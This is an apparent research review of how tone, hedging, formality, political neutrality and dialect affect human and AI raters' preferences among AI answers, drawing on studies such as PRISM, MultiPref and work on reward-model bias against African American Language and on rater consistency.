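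The final experiment took place on the live BBC News website. An article gave the unemployment rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 readers answered a short survey. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but did not clearly reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. This test was more realistic than the others, although the range was narrow and the survey included only readers who chose to answer it.

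Kerr and colleagues repeated the comparison early in the COVID-19 pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. One version added a range from 10% to 34%, and another added a statement that the percentage was uncertain. The range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. In a second study with 2,309 people in the UK, ranges had similarly small effects for current and projected deaths. Kerr and colleagues conclude from the two studies that stating uncertainty without a range can reduce trust in both the number and its source.

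### Four kinds of scientific uncertainty

Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 publications, which reported 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. They sorted the hedges into four kinds:

- Technical uncertainty: A range, probability or margin of error. Gustafson and Rice found only positive effects or none.
- Deficient uncertainty: A known gap in the evidence, such as a study's limitations. Results were mixed.
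- Scientific uncertainty: A reminder that later research could change any finding. Few experiments tested this, and their results were mixed too.
- Consensus uncertainty: Disagreement among experts or conflict between studies. Most of the negative results came from this kind.

Reports of disagreement among experts may do so badly because they give readers a reason to reject the claim. They suggest that a different answer may be right, whereas a margin of error leaves the best estimate in place.

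The pattern is less clear in their list of individual studies. Disagreement had negative effects in 17 publications, but it lowered perceived credibility in only about four. In many of the others, readers mainly came to see scientists as less certain, as they should after reading about a disagreement. Technical uncertainty also had at least one negative effect. In a study by Johnson and Slovic (1995), it made the source seem more trustworthy but less expert.

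Gustafson and Rice counted significant results without estimating an average effect. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined the results of 43 articles. Admitting the limits of scientific knowledge slightly raised perceived credibility (d = 0.09). Technical uncertainty and disagreement did not affect credibility, but both made attitudes slightly less favourable (d = −0.15 and −0.12).

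The two reviews don't define technical uncertainty in the same way. Guo and colleagues give "it could be somewhat higher or lower" as an example of it, while Gustafson and Rice classify that kind of statement as deficient uncertainty. This might explain part of the difference, since van der Bles and colleagues found that such statements do more harm than ranges.

The best current estimate is that expressing uncertainty has almost no effect on trust in the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found no overall effect. Individually, 23 of the studies found no clear effect. The result was the same for the seven studies without major design flaws. But most of the 28 studies used made-up situations with no real communicator, so they provide less evidence about sources that readers already have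 opinions about.

### Who hedges and about what

In Jensen's 2008 experiment, caveats built more trust when they came from the scientists who had done the research than from outside scientists. Torres Vera, in *Hitting the brakes on the hype train*, describes a similar result from a later study by Ratcliff and Wicke. Calling research certain or uncertain had little effect on trust, but researchers seemed more objective when they disclosed the uncertainty themselves. Volunteering a weakness suggests honesty, while one that an outsider points out may look like something the researchers missed or hid.

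The effect of uncertainty also depends on the topic, in ways that are hard to predict. Gustafson and Rice (2019) tested all four kinds of uncertainty on 2,247 Americans in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics*. Most had no effect. Disagreement among scientists had some negative effects for climate change, but not for food labels or dangerous machinery. Gustafson and Rice's review describes another study in which uncertainty reduced credibility when the topic was dioxin in sewage sludge, but increased it when the topic was the return of grey wolves to populated areas.

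Readers' existing beliefs may also affect how they respond to uncertainty. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected uncertainty to reduce trust more when the evidence supported what readers already believed. By contrast, van der Bles and colleagues found that attitudes to immigration did not change how people reacted to a hedged migration figure. A migration total may be a weak test of this idea, because people who disagree about immigration can accept the same number.

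Finally, a hedge can reduce trust by revealing that the evidence is poor. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) studied this in three experiments with 6,489 people, reported in *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*. Readers had less trust in an infographic about eye protection against COVID-19 when it indicated that the evidence was low quality.

*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* reports trials on the same subject in Norway and the United States. Adding a margin of error to a plain-language summary made the information seem less trustworthy in Norway, but the effect in the United States was smaller and could have been due to chance. Reporting uncertainty also made people less likely to say they would wear glasses for protection during a surge in cases. That is a sensible response to weak evidence, and a rater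 who rates such a text less trustworthy may have understood the hedge correctly.

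## Formal and impartial language

Votes on AI answers show a preference for formality more clearly than one for low emotion or hedging. The more formal answer wins more than half the time in MultiPref, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. PRISM's participants also favour a neutral, non-partisan tone if the answer still addresses the question. But the preference for formality is weak on Chatbot Arena, and Reddit voters tend to prefer slang.

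### Formal and casual answers

The table gives win rates based on the labels of Findeis and colleagues, calculated as before, with strength in brackets.

| Answer with more of the trait | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal language | 62% (0.08) | 53% (0.03) | 65% (0.17) |
| Casual language | 60% (0.01) | 60% (0.02) | 35% (−0.05) |
| Polite | 71% (0.14) | 51% (0.01) | 63% (0.15) |
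| Avoidant tone | 49% (0.00) | 17% (−0.07) | 41% (−0.06) |

In PRISM, formality has the second-highest strength of the 40 traits, after length. One answer is more formal than the other in 59% of pairs. Out of 10,000 pairs, the more formal answer would win about 3,800 and lose about 2,100.

Formal and casual answers both win in the figures for MultiPref and Chatbot Arena. This is possible because the AI labeller assessed the two traits separately. In MultiPref, it labelled 37% of pairs as differing in formality but only 7% as differing in casualness. It probably labels an answer "more casual" only when the answer is very chatty, which some users may have asked for. Voters could prefer formal text to plain text and still like a chatty reply to a chatty question.

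These labels are questionable. Findeis and colleagues did not check either one against human judgments, and two AI labellers give conflicting results for both. Compared with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores as more formal with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the labeller (0.17) but less formal with Claude Haiku 4.5 (−0.26).

Length may also explain part of the result, since formal wording often takes more words and PRISM's participants tended to choose longer answers. At equal length, Movva and colleagues find a smaller effect in PRISM for a similar feature, a neutral and formal tone that avoids inflammatory or partisan language. This tone gained 9 points, which means a win rate of about 54% or 55%.

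### Neutral answers on contested subjects

PRISM encouraged participants to discuss divisive subjects such as abortion and religion. The next table shows how features of the answers changed their predicted win rate, again with length held equal.

| Feature of the answer in PRISM | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|
| Responds to a question about abortion with substantive information | +11 |
| Neutral, formal tone without inflammatory or partisan language | +9 |
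| Neutral, on-topic discussion of religion | +9 |
| Avoids moral or political judgments and controversial topics | +8 |
| Does not present both sides' arguments | 0 |
| Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| Declines to express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Lacks substantive information on Israel and Palestine | −18 |

Participants in PRISM seem to want a chatbot to discuss abortion without arguing for a side. Suppose one chatbot, asked whether abortion should be legal, replies that only a bigot could oppose it, another replies that, as an AI, it has no opinion on such matters, and a third explains the current law and why people disagree about it. The pattern in PRISM suggests that participants would usually prefer the third answer.

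Movva and colleagues conclude that participants prefer answers that present multiple viewpoints. Their results only partly support this, because leaving out one side's arguments made no difference. Participants may care more about a calm, informative answer than about equal space for each side.

It also seems odd that avoiding judgments gained 8 points while declining to give an opinion lost 14. Participants may dislike being told that a chatbot won't give an opinion more than they dislike not getting one. A chatbot can describe a debate without mentioning that it won't take part. Answers that did not mention being an AI gained 8 points, which fits this explanation. But answers that decline to give an opinion may also contain less information.

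In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested balance more directly. They took 200 questions from Reddit posts on 20 divisive American issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. For each question, five AI models wrote a normal answer. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Then 7,434 people in the United States stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each.

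The researchers define a neutral answer by how much each side approves of it. They first look for answers where no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The most neutral of these is the one both sides approve of most equally. The balanced answer met this definition more often than any other type. Approval from the two sides differed by less than 5% on average.

People approved slightly more of answers that took their side than of balanced ones, but the average difference was less than 10%. A group can therefore favour impartial answers overall even if none of its members prefers them to answers that agree with their own view.

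A balanced answer can get a higher average rating than a one-sided answer even if every rater prefers an answer that agrees with them. As an invented example, suppose a group is split evenly on gun control, and everyone rates an answer that agrees with them 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, one that disagrees 0.40, and a balanced one 0.74. A one-sided answer then averages 0.60, compared with 0.74 for the balanced answer.

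Half the group prefers the one-sided answer by 0.06, and the other half prefers the balanced answer by 0.34. People vote more consistently when they see a large difference, so the balanced answer should win more than half the votes if the group chooses between the two. The penalty for definitive opinions in PRISM could arise the same way.

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) reports that Westwood and colleagues (2025) had people judge the political slant of AI answers and also found a preference for more neutral ones. These findings don't show a preference for formal wording, because a balanced answer can be casual. Stray and colleagues varied which arguments an answer contained but not its register.

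### Where informality wins

Movva and colleagues found that informal language or slang gained 7 points on Reddit. Chatbot Arena visitors also favoured an informal tone with jokes and exclamations, but PRISM's participants penalised it. Differences in the answers' topics, the raters or the instructions could each explain this.

Instructions about quality are the least likely explanation, because none of the three sources gave any. PRISM encouraged participants to raise contentious subjects, but any effect of that instruction would come from the change in topic.

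Topic is a plausible explanation because a joke that suits a question about films can seem callous in an answer about abortion. However, MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Chatbot Arena, and formal answers win 62% of the relevant pairs in MultiPref, compared with 53% in Chatbot Arena. MultiPref's annotators were judging answers to other people's questions, so they may have rewarded answers that looked professional. The comparison between the two datasets is only suggestive because their prompts partly differ.

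Community Alignment gives another reason to doubt that raters always prefer a detached style on serious subjects. According to Movva and colleagues, its annotators, like PRISM's participants, were told to start conversations about values. Yet impersonal, analytical descriptions lost 9 points. But an answer can be formal without being impersonal, and the answers in Community Alignment differ little in style.

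The raters also differ. Reddit voters often belong to communities with their own slang, and Chatbot Arena visitors come by choice, sometimes to play. PRISM's participants came from many countries, and some may have found English slang harder to follow. PRISM's casual answers could also have come from its weaker models, in which case participants may have disliked their quality more than their casual language.

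Comparing conversations within one dataset would separate some of these explanations. Findeis and colleagues already label Chatbot Arena conversations by topic. If formal answers win much more often there when people ask about politics or religion, topic matters even among the same kind of voters. Showing the same pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena visitors and PRISM participants would test whether the choice of raters matters. Ideally, each pair would contain a formal and a casual rewrite of the same answer, and the questions would include both divisive and everyday ones.

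### AI judges and formality

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters, and at least one of these models favors formal language more than people do. In MultiPref, GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs as the human annotators. Findeis and colleagues divided the human votes into four sets, two from experts and two from non-experts. The strength of formal language was 0.10 to 0.13 in the human sets and 0.17 for GPT-4-Turbo. The pooled human figure in the first table, 0.08, is lower than the figure for any of the four sets, so differences of a few hundredths may not mean much.

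GPT-4-Turbo also favoured long, structured answers more strongly than people did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that AI judges may follow simpler rules, which a list of traits can capture more easily. Human votes may also be noisier, and random votes would push every strength towards zero.

But noise alone should shrink all the strengths by about the same proportion. The table compares GPT-4-Turbo with the average of the four human sets.

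| Trait | Human average | GPT-4-Turbo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordier | 0.34 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| More structured formatting | 0.24 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.16 | 0.21 | 1.3 |
| More formal language | 0.12 | 0.17 | 1.5 |

GPT-4-Turbo's preference for formal language is about one and a half times as strong as that of human raters. This gap is larger than the gaps for length and formatting, which suggests a real difference in preferences. However, GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and newer judges may behave differently.

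### Insults and technical terms

Neutral wording is sometimes rated higher because the alternative is rude. König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, found that aggressive language made science communicators seem less trustworthy and their information less credible in a scientific debate. Where the neutral version criticised methodological mistakes, the aggressive version called them "really dumb".

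The extra words are informal and emotional, and they also insult another researcher. A reader may object to the insult without generally preferring formal or unemotional text. The same problem affects the PRISM feature that combines a neutral, formal tone with avoiding inflammatory language.

Hostility damages a writer's image more than it reduces their persuasiveness. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* (Schmid and Werner, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,226 people in the United States. Participants read an invented social media discussion in which one person spread misinformation about a vaccine or genetically modified food. In some versions, another person corrected it. Each person's tone could be neutral or hostile.

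Schmid and Werner expected hostility to make both sides less persuasive. It consistently made messages seem less competent but had little effect on participants' attitudes or on their willingness to be vaccinated or buy the food. Most of the combined effects were smaller than a d of 0.2, the smallest effect the researchers considered important. Leaving the misinformation unanswered did more harm than answering it rudely. As with angry reviews, raters judged the messages more harshly for their tone but were still influenced by them.

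Formal vocabulary can reduce credibility. König and Jucks describe a study by Thon and Jucks in which health forum authors seemed more trustworthy, and their information more credible, when they wrote "heart attack" instead of "myocardial infarction". People who want a respectful answer may still prefer everyday words.

### Standard English and African American Language

A preference for "proper" language can also hide a prejudice against people who speak differently. African American Language (AAL), a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, has its own rules of grammar and pronunciation. For example, a speaker can leave out "is" where mainstream English requires it. Someone who hears AAL as careless mainstream English is mistaken. AAL is a dialect, not a register, so people can speak it formally or informally.

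*Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines whether reward models penalise AAL. The researchers started with prompts and pairs of answers from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and removed the coding questions. They then used software to translate the text into AAL. The software applied ten grammar rules, which three AAL speakers had checked, and ten rules that change spelling to reflect pronunciation. The researchers tested 17 reward models in three ways:

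- Accuracy: The models picked the better of two answers less often in AAL. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured the answer "1234" when the same exchange was in AAL.
- Scores for the same answer: All 17 models gave higher scores to the mainstream version than to its AAL translation, with d between 0.44 and 1.03.
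- Matching the user: When the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models still preferred a mainstream reply to an AAL one.

The second result was much less clear for texts written by people. On pairs of AAL texts and human translations into mainstream English, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher and two showed no clear difference. These texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts, so they were unlike the text reward models are trained on. But the software's translations may also sound unnatural, so the models could be penalising awkward text as well as dialect.

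The study shows a bias in reward models, at least on translated text, but it does not show that raters caused it. Nobody asked raters to compare AAL with mainstream English. The researchers find that AAL is scarce in preference datasets, so raters had few chances to favor or reject it. Reward models may have learned the bias from the text they were trained on before any human feedback, or may handle unfamiliar language badly.

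Raters could still contribute to the bias against African American Language (AAL). *Rejected Dialects* cites earlier work showing that people and software are more likely to label tweets in AAL as offensive. A rater with that prejudice could give a harmless answer in AAL a lower safety rating.

Speakers of African American Language (AAL) do not always want a chatbot to use the dialect. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), they trusted an AI agent that used standard English slightly more than one that used AAL (d = 0.19), found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and preferred it when they had to choose (d = 0.44). People who use queer slang had no clear preference between the standard English agent and one that used their slang. *Finding A Voice* (Finch et al., 2025) asked people whether a chatbot seemed trustworthy, caring, offensive or similar to them. According to *Rejected Dialects*,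 AAL speakers rated the AAL chatbot as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than the standard English one.

These speakers don't necessarily think less of their own dialect. They may find it false or mocking when a company's software imitates it, and might react differently to a person who uses it. Their ratings are a reason not to make chatbots copy every user's dialect, but they don't justify scoring a human writer lower for using AAL.

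A preference for standard English looks most like prejudice when dialect lowers ratings of qualities it doesn't affect, such as whether a claim is true or a writer is competent. The preference is easier to defend when a reader can't understand the text. It is harder to judge when it comes from expectations about the setting. A rater may mark down African American Language in a business letter because business letters normally use mainstream English, but that convention itself reflects whose English counts as standard.

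An experiment could separate register from dialect by giving raters the same advice in four versions: formal and casual mainstream English, and formal and casual AAL, all written by fluent speakers. Raters who care only about formality should prefer the formal version in both dialects and rate the two formal versions about equally. If raters score formal AAL below casual mainstream English, formality can't be the reason.

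## Considered preferences or shortcuts

When raters choose one tone over another, they may be expressing a considered preference, one they would keep after adequate information, time and reflection. They may also be using tone as a shortcut to guess at something harder to judge, such as accuracy. Current evidence doesn't show which is more common. None of the studies found here had raters reconsider a choice about tone, so the closest evidence comes from raters who were judging something else.

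### What makes a preference considered

The idea comes from moral philosophy. John Rawls wanted to test moral principles only against judgments that people make under good conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls required that a person have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge correctly. The person should be reasonably well informed, should not be scared or upset, and should have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also set aside judgments that people make hesitantly. Another encyclopedia entry, also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, includes judgments that change over time among those to set aside.

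A paid annotator can easily fail to meet these conditions. Someone comparing two answers about tax law at the end of a long shift may know little about tax, be too tired to concentrate, and earn more by finishing quickly.

Rawls was writing about moral judgments, but tone is often a matter of taste, so two later accounts of what people want fit it better. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Suppose someone dislikes slang in medical advice because they assume that only unqualified people use it. If the dislike would fade once they had met several good doctors who talk that way, it is not rational in Brandt's sense.

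Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual self to want. This allows for the two selves having different needs. A fully informed patient would not need anyone to explain their illness, but would still want their actual, confused self to get an explanation.

No rater is fully informed, and neither account specifies how much reflection is enough. Strict conditions can also exclude too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who think hesitant judgments should be considered, because a person may find good support for them later. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, argue for dropping all of Rawls's entry conditions and dealing with distorted judgments during reflection. On their view, a developer would have no reason to delete hesitant votes before asking why raters cast them.

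### Preferences that people construct

The main objection to this is that many raters may have no settled preference. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people considered two kinds of bet, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. One explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference as they answer, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

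Something similar may happen with AI answers. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, scores and direct choices disagreed in more than half of comparisons, although ties account for some of the disagreement.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold their choices. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the answer they had rejected under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps.

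One of these swaps replaced a hedged answer with an assertive one. The question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that began by saying there were "several possible explanations" and then described a link with the planet Venus. The explanation page instead showed a flat statement that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised this wrong answer as "specific and accurate". A single case can't show how often people choose a hedged answer and then defend an assertive one.

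The experiment does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. The explanation page showed only one answer, so participants had nothing to compare it with. A person can choose for good reasons and then forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose. Some participants who did not report a swap still gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally picked.

One reply to the broader objection is that an unsteady choice can still carry information. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, even though they argue that many ratings of AI answers do not express real preferences. Someone who picks answer A over answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A. They contrast this with a "non-attitude", a response from someone who has no view at all. Their example is the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that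 people's answers to some political questions changed almost at random from one survey to the next.

People can form a preference while choosing and still have considered it. A couple may have no favourite wedding reading until they compare a few, and then never regret their choice. On Railton's account, it matters where informed reflection would lead, not whether the preference existed beforehand. But this defence works only if reflection leads to roughly the same preference each time. If the result depends on which argument a person hears first, they may have several considered preferences, or none.

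### Quick rules and careful thought

In 1980, the psychologist Shelly Chaiken contrasted systematic processing, in which people examine the arguments in a persuasive message, with heuristic processing, in which they apply simple rules such as "experts are usually right". Richard Petty and John Cacioppo drew a similar line between a "central" and a "peripheral" route to persuasion. In both accounts, people think harder when the topic matters to them and they can assess the arguments.

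In 1981, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman gave students arguments for a compulsory final exam, telling some that it might start the next year and others that it might start in ten years. Students whom the exam could affect responded more to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded more to the speaker's expertise. Raters who grade answers to a stranger's question are also unlikely to be affected by the answers, so they may rely more on tone.

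But relying on tone is not always a shortcut. Petty and Cacioppo recognised that the same feature can persuade in different ways. Sympathy can act as a shortcut if a rater assumes that kind people are trustworthy, but it can also be a merit in a reply to someone who is grieving, or make a reader pay more attention to the rest of the text. Chaiken added that people can use shortcuts and careful evaluation at once, so tone may influence even a rater who checks every fact.

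Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that quick rules can also be accurate. He and Daniel Goldstein studied a rule called "take the best", using questions such as which of two German cities is larger. The rule checks clues in order of reliability and stops at the first one that separates the two cities. One clue is whether a city has a team in the top football league. In their 1996 tests, the rule did about as well as methods that combined all the clues. Its success depends on the setting, because a clue that works for German cities may be useless elsewhere.

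A fast choice is not necessarily shallow, because the rater may be using a reliable clue or may have formed the preference long ago. For example, an experienced cancer nurse might need only a second to reject a chirpy answer about chemotherapy.

Raters who choose slowly are not always thinking carefully, either. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 people to compare 1,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, and three people judged each pair. The text was blurry until a participant moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers record what people read and for how long.

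Pairs of raters who disagreed read more slowly than pairs who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two answers. The researchers take this as a sign of indecision. Both groups read about the same share of the words, so the raters who disagreed did not skim more.

Raters who agreed were more likely to have re-read something, so some kinds of effort may help. But agreement is an imperfect measure of careful judgment, because three raters can agree by relying on the same poor clue.

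Rushing does not clearly make raters favour muted text, either. The memory experiment by Yin and colleagues gave tentative evidence that marking down an angry review may take more thought than accepting it.

### Do raters repeat their choices?

Stability may be a better test than speed, because people should usually repeat a considered choice when nothing relevant has changed.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few studies to directly measure how consistently people choose between AI answers. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them, and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called the answer "much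 better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons, chance could explain that gap.

A simple model helps to interpret the 68%. Suppose a rater has a fixed probability p of choosing one of the answers each time. The probability of making the same choice twice is:

p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.8, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. The result therefore fits a rater with a real but unsteady preference, who would choose the same answer about four times out of five. The true figure may be a little higher, because the researchers counted a switch to "about the same" as a change.

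People may be more consistent when they describe answers than when they choose between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay, every new rating was within one point of the original. But this standard is easier to meet, since a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" on a five-point preference scale would also be within one point.

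Neither study tested tone. A rater could be consistent about warmth but inconsistent about the use of personal information, or the other way round.

#### Harm labels that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues report that for 18.6% of prompts, removing the less consistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on whether the prompt is harmful.

The ratings come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

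inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores

A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The researchers then repeatedly drew groups of five raters and took a majority vote on each prompt.

The 18.6% figure is hard to match to their detailed results. Compared with votes drawn from all raters, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the researchers used only the more consistent raters, and for 11 when they used only the less consistent ones. The two counts add up to 28, or about 18.7%, so the published figure may combine them.

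The ratio also doesn't measure whether people give the same answer twice. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a question about how common self-harm is and 95 to a request for methods. That is a sensible distinction, but it counts as inconsistency under the ratio. The problem is especially relevant here because the prompts deliberately range from harmless to clearly harmful. Many are also borderline, so a small change in who votes can easily change the verdict.

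More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the overall verdict more lenient. But the consistency measure may create some of this difference, since someone who scores every self-harm prompt close to 100 will have low variance on that theme.

#### The same answer, scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues also found PRISM participants who had scored the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of the 683 pairs of matching exchanges (20%), the participant's two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

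Another participant scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The researchers suggest that the answer could look balanced one time and evasive another. If so, a single rater can have both of the reactions to neutral text that appear across PRISM. But PRISM shows participants up to four answers at once, so the score may also have changed because the other answers were different.

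The researchers also report that the typical PRISM participant gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar prompts. That figure may be too high, because they looked for similar prompts and participants often score several answers to one prompt. Some of the "conflicts" could be answers that deserved different scores.

Wording can also change how harmful a text seems. PluriHarms contains two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One contains the phrase "ignoring alarms" and the other "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms". Ghafouri and colleagues consider the requests equivalent, but raters gave the first an average harm rating of 79.6 and the second 64.7. The more technical wording may have made a dangerous request sound safer. But this is only one pair, and the requests differ in other details.

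#### Strain as an untested explanation

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful or distressing work gradually changes what raters reward. They call this "rater state shift" and do not present it as a finding.

They expect strained raters to favour answers that comfort and validate the user immediately, which is the opposite of preferring muted text. They expect this tendency to grow as raters see more distressing material, and to be strongest on prompts about trauma, loneliness or loss and weakest on neutral requests for information.

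If strain makes raters favor more comforting answers, collecting more ratings would not remove the bias. The errors push in the same direction, so they don't cancel out across many raters as random errors tend to. Suppose raters work under strain for a fraction f of comparisons, and strain raises the chance that they choose the more comforting answer by δ. That answer's overall win rate then rises by f × δ. If strain affects 20% of comparisons and adds 15 percentage points, the win rate rises by 3 points, from 50% to 53%, for example.

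Those numbers are illustrations. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who review violent and abusive material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim direct evidence from people who compare AI answers. To test whether the preference grows with exposure, researchers would need companies' private records of who rated what and when. If the hypothesis is right, some votes for warmth would fail Rawls's condition that people should not be upset when they judge.

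### Do experts and careful readers choose differently?

People who know more about a subject should need to rely less on an answer's surface features. Findeis and colleagues found a small difference in this direction in MultiPref. The preference for wordier answers had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert votes, compared with 0.37 in both non-expert sets. For formal language, the strength was 0.10 and 0.11 among experts and 0.12 and 0.13 among non-experts.

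Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts may follow simpler rules. Noisier votes from experts could also explain the gap, since it is about one-sixth for both length and formality. Experts might also vote partly on accuracy, which would make length and formality less important to them. Votes alone can't separate these explanations.

Experts still favoured longer and more formal answers, so greater knowledge did not remove these preferences. Emotion and confidence were not among the five traits on which the groups of raters differed most, so this comparison provides little evidence about warmth or hedging.

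Raters' effort matters as well as their knowledge, and they often don't read to the end. De Langis and colleagues found that participants rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on. They skipped about 22 words in the answers they rejected and 16 in the ones they chose. Some of the skipped words were probably ones such as "the", which people barely pause on.

This reading pattern could distort votes about tone. Almost every rater will see a cheerful greeting or a confident first sentence, but some will miss a caveat in the last line. A rater who votes for an answer that ends with a caveat may therefore not have approved of the caveat, or even read it. Putting the same caveat at the start for some raters and at the end for others would test this.

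### Do raters' reasons match their choices?

Asking people why they chose an answer may show whether tone mattered. Some annotators in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing, and Movva and colleagues used 5,000 of these explanations to check the features their software had found. For each pair of answers, an AI judge decided whether the annotator's explanation matched any of the roughly four features on which the answers differed.

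It found a match for 60.4% of explanations. When the researchers used random features that did not distinguish the two answers, the figure was 33.3%, presumably because many explanations are vague enough to fit almost anything. The result is therefore about 41% of the way from the random rate to a perfect match:

(60.4 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3) ≈ 0.41

Raters can often name a real difference between two answers, but that difference may not be what made them choose. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed this with four identical pairs of stockings. Wu describes how people preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. They explained their choice by describing nonexistent differences between the stockings, and nobody mentioned position.

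A rater who likes an answer's confident tone could make a similar mistake. The tone may make the answer seem accurate, so the rater sincerely says they chose it for its accuracy. If the answer is also more detailed, a researcher will find this explanation convincing.

The way researchers ask raters to explain their choices can hide the influence of tone. De Langis and colleagues gave participants five reasons to choose from: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. Someone who chose an answer for its kindness had to call it "more helpful" or select "other".

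A fluent explanation also does not show that the preference behind it is real. In Wu's experiment, when people did not notice that answers had been swapped, their explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

Raters' stated reasons are more useful when we treat them as predictions. If a rater says accuracy decided their choice, they should change it when they learn the answer they chose is wrong. If they don't, either accuracy was not the reason or something else mattered more.

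### Does tone predict accuracy?

Even if raters do use tone as a shortcut, it may be a good one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein measure how useful a clue is by its cue validity:

cue validity = R / (R + W)

For tone, R is the number of pairs in which the answer with that tone is more accurate, and W is the number in which it is less accurate. Pairs in which both answers have the tone, or neither does, don't count. A cue validity of 50% means the cue predicts accuracy no better than a coin toss.

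The 71% calculated earlier from Zhou and colleagues' results is an estimate of the cue validity of confident wording, though it may not apply to current chatbots.

A hedge is useful evidence that a claim may be wrong only if the writer hedges more when they are more likely to be wrong. Hedging did not provide that evidence in the study by Hosking and colleagues, because the caution came from an instruction rather than from a model's uncertainty about a particular fact.

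None of the studies described here measures whether calm AI answers are more accurate than emotional ones, so they give no comparable figure for calm wording. The evidence about human speakers and writers is mixed, since distress does not indicate whether a witness is honest, and enthusiasm can come from a sales pitch or from real satisfaction.

A clue with a validity of 71% points to the wrong answer in 29% of the pairs where it applies. That may be good enough for choosing between two pieces of film trivia, but it doesn't justify skipping a quick check of something important, such as a dose of medicine.

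### A drug dose and a bereavement

Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a feverish toddler. One answer gives a dose in calm, precise sentences. Another gives a different dose, with exclamation marks and sympathy for the worried parent. The parent can't tell which dose is right and chooses the calm answer because it sounds like something a pharmacist would say.

The parent is using tone as evidence of accuracy. If a pharmacist then says that the excited answer has the right dose, the parent should switch immediately. The parent originally chose the calm answer to get the right dose, not out of a considered preference for calm wording.

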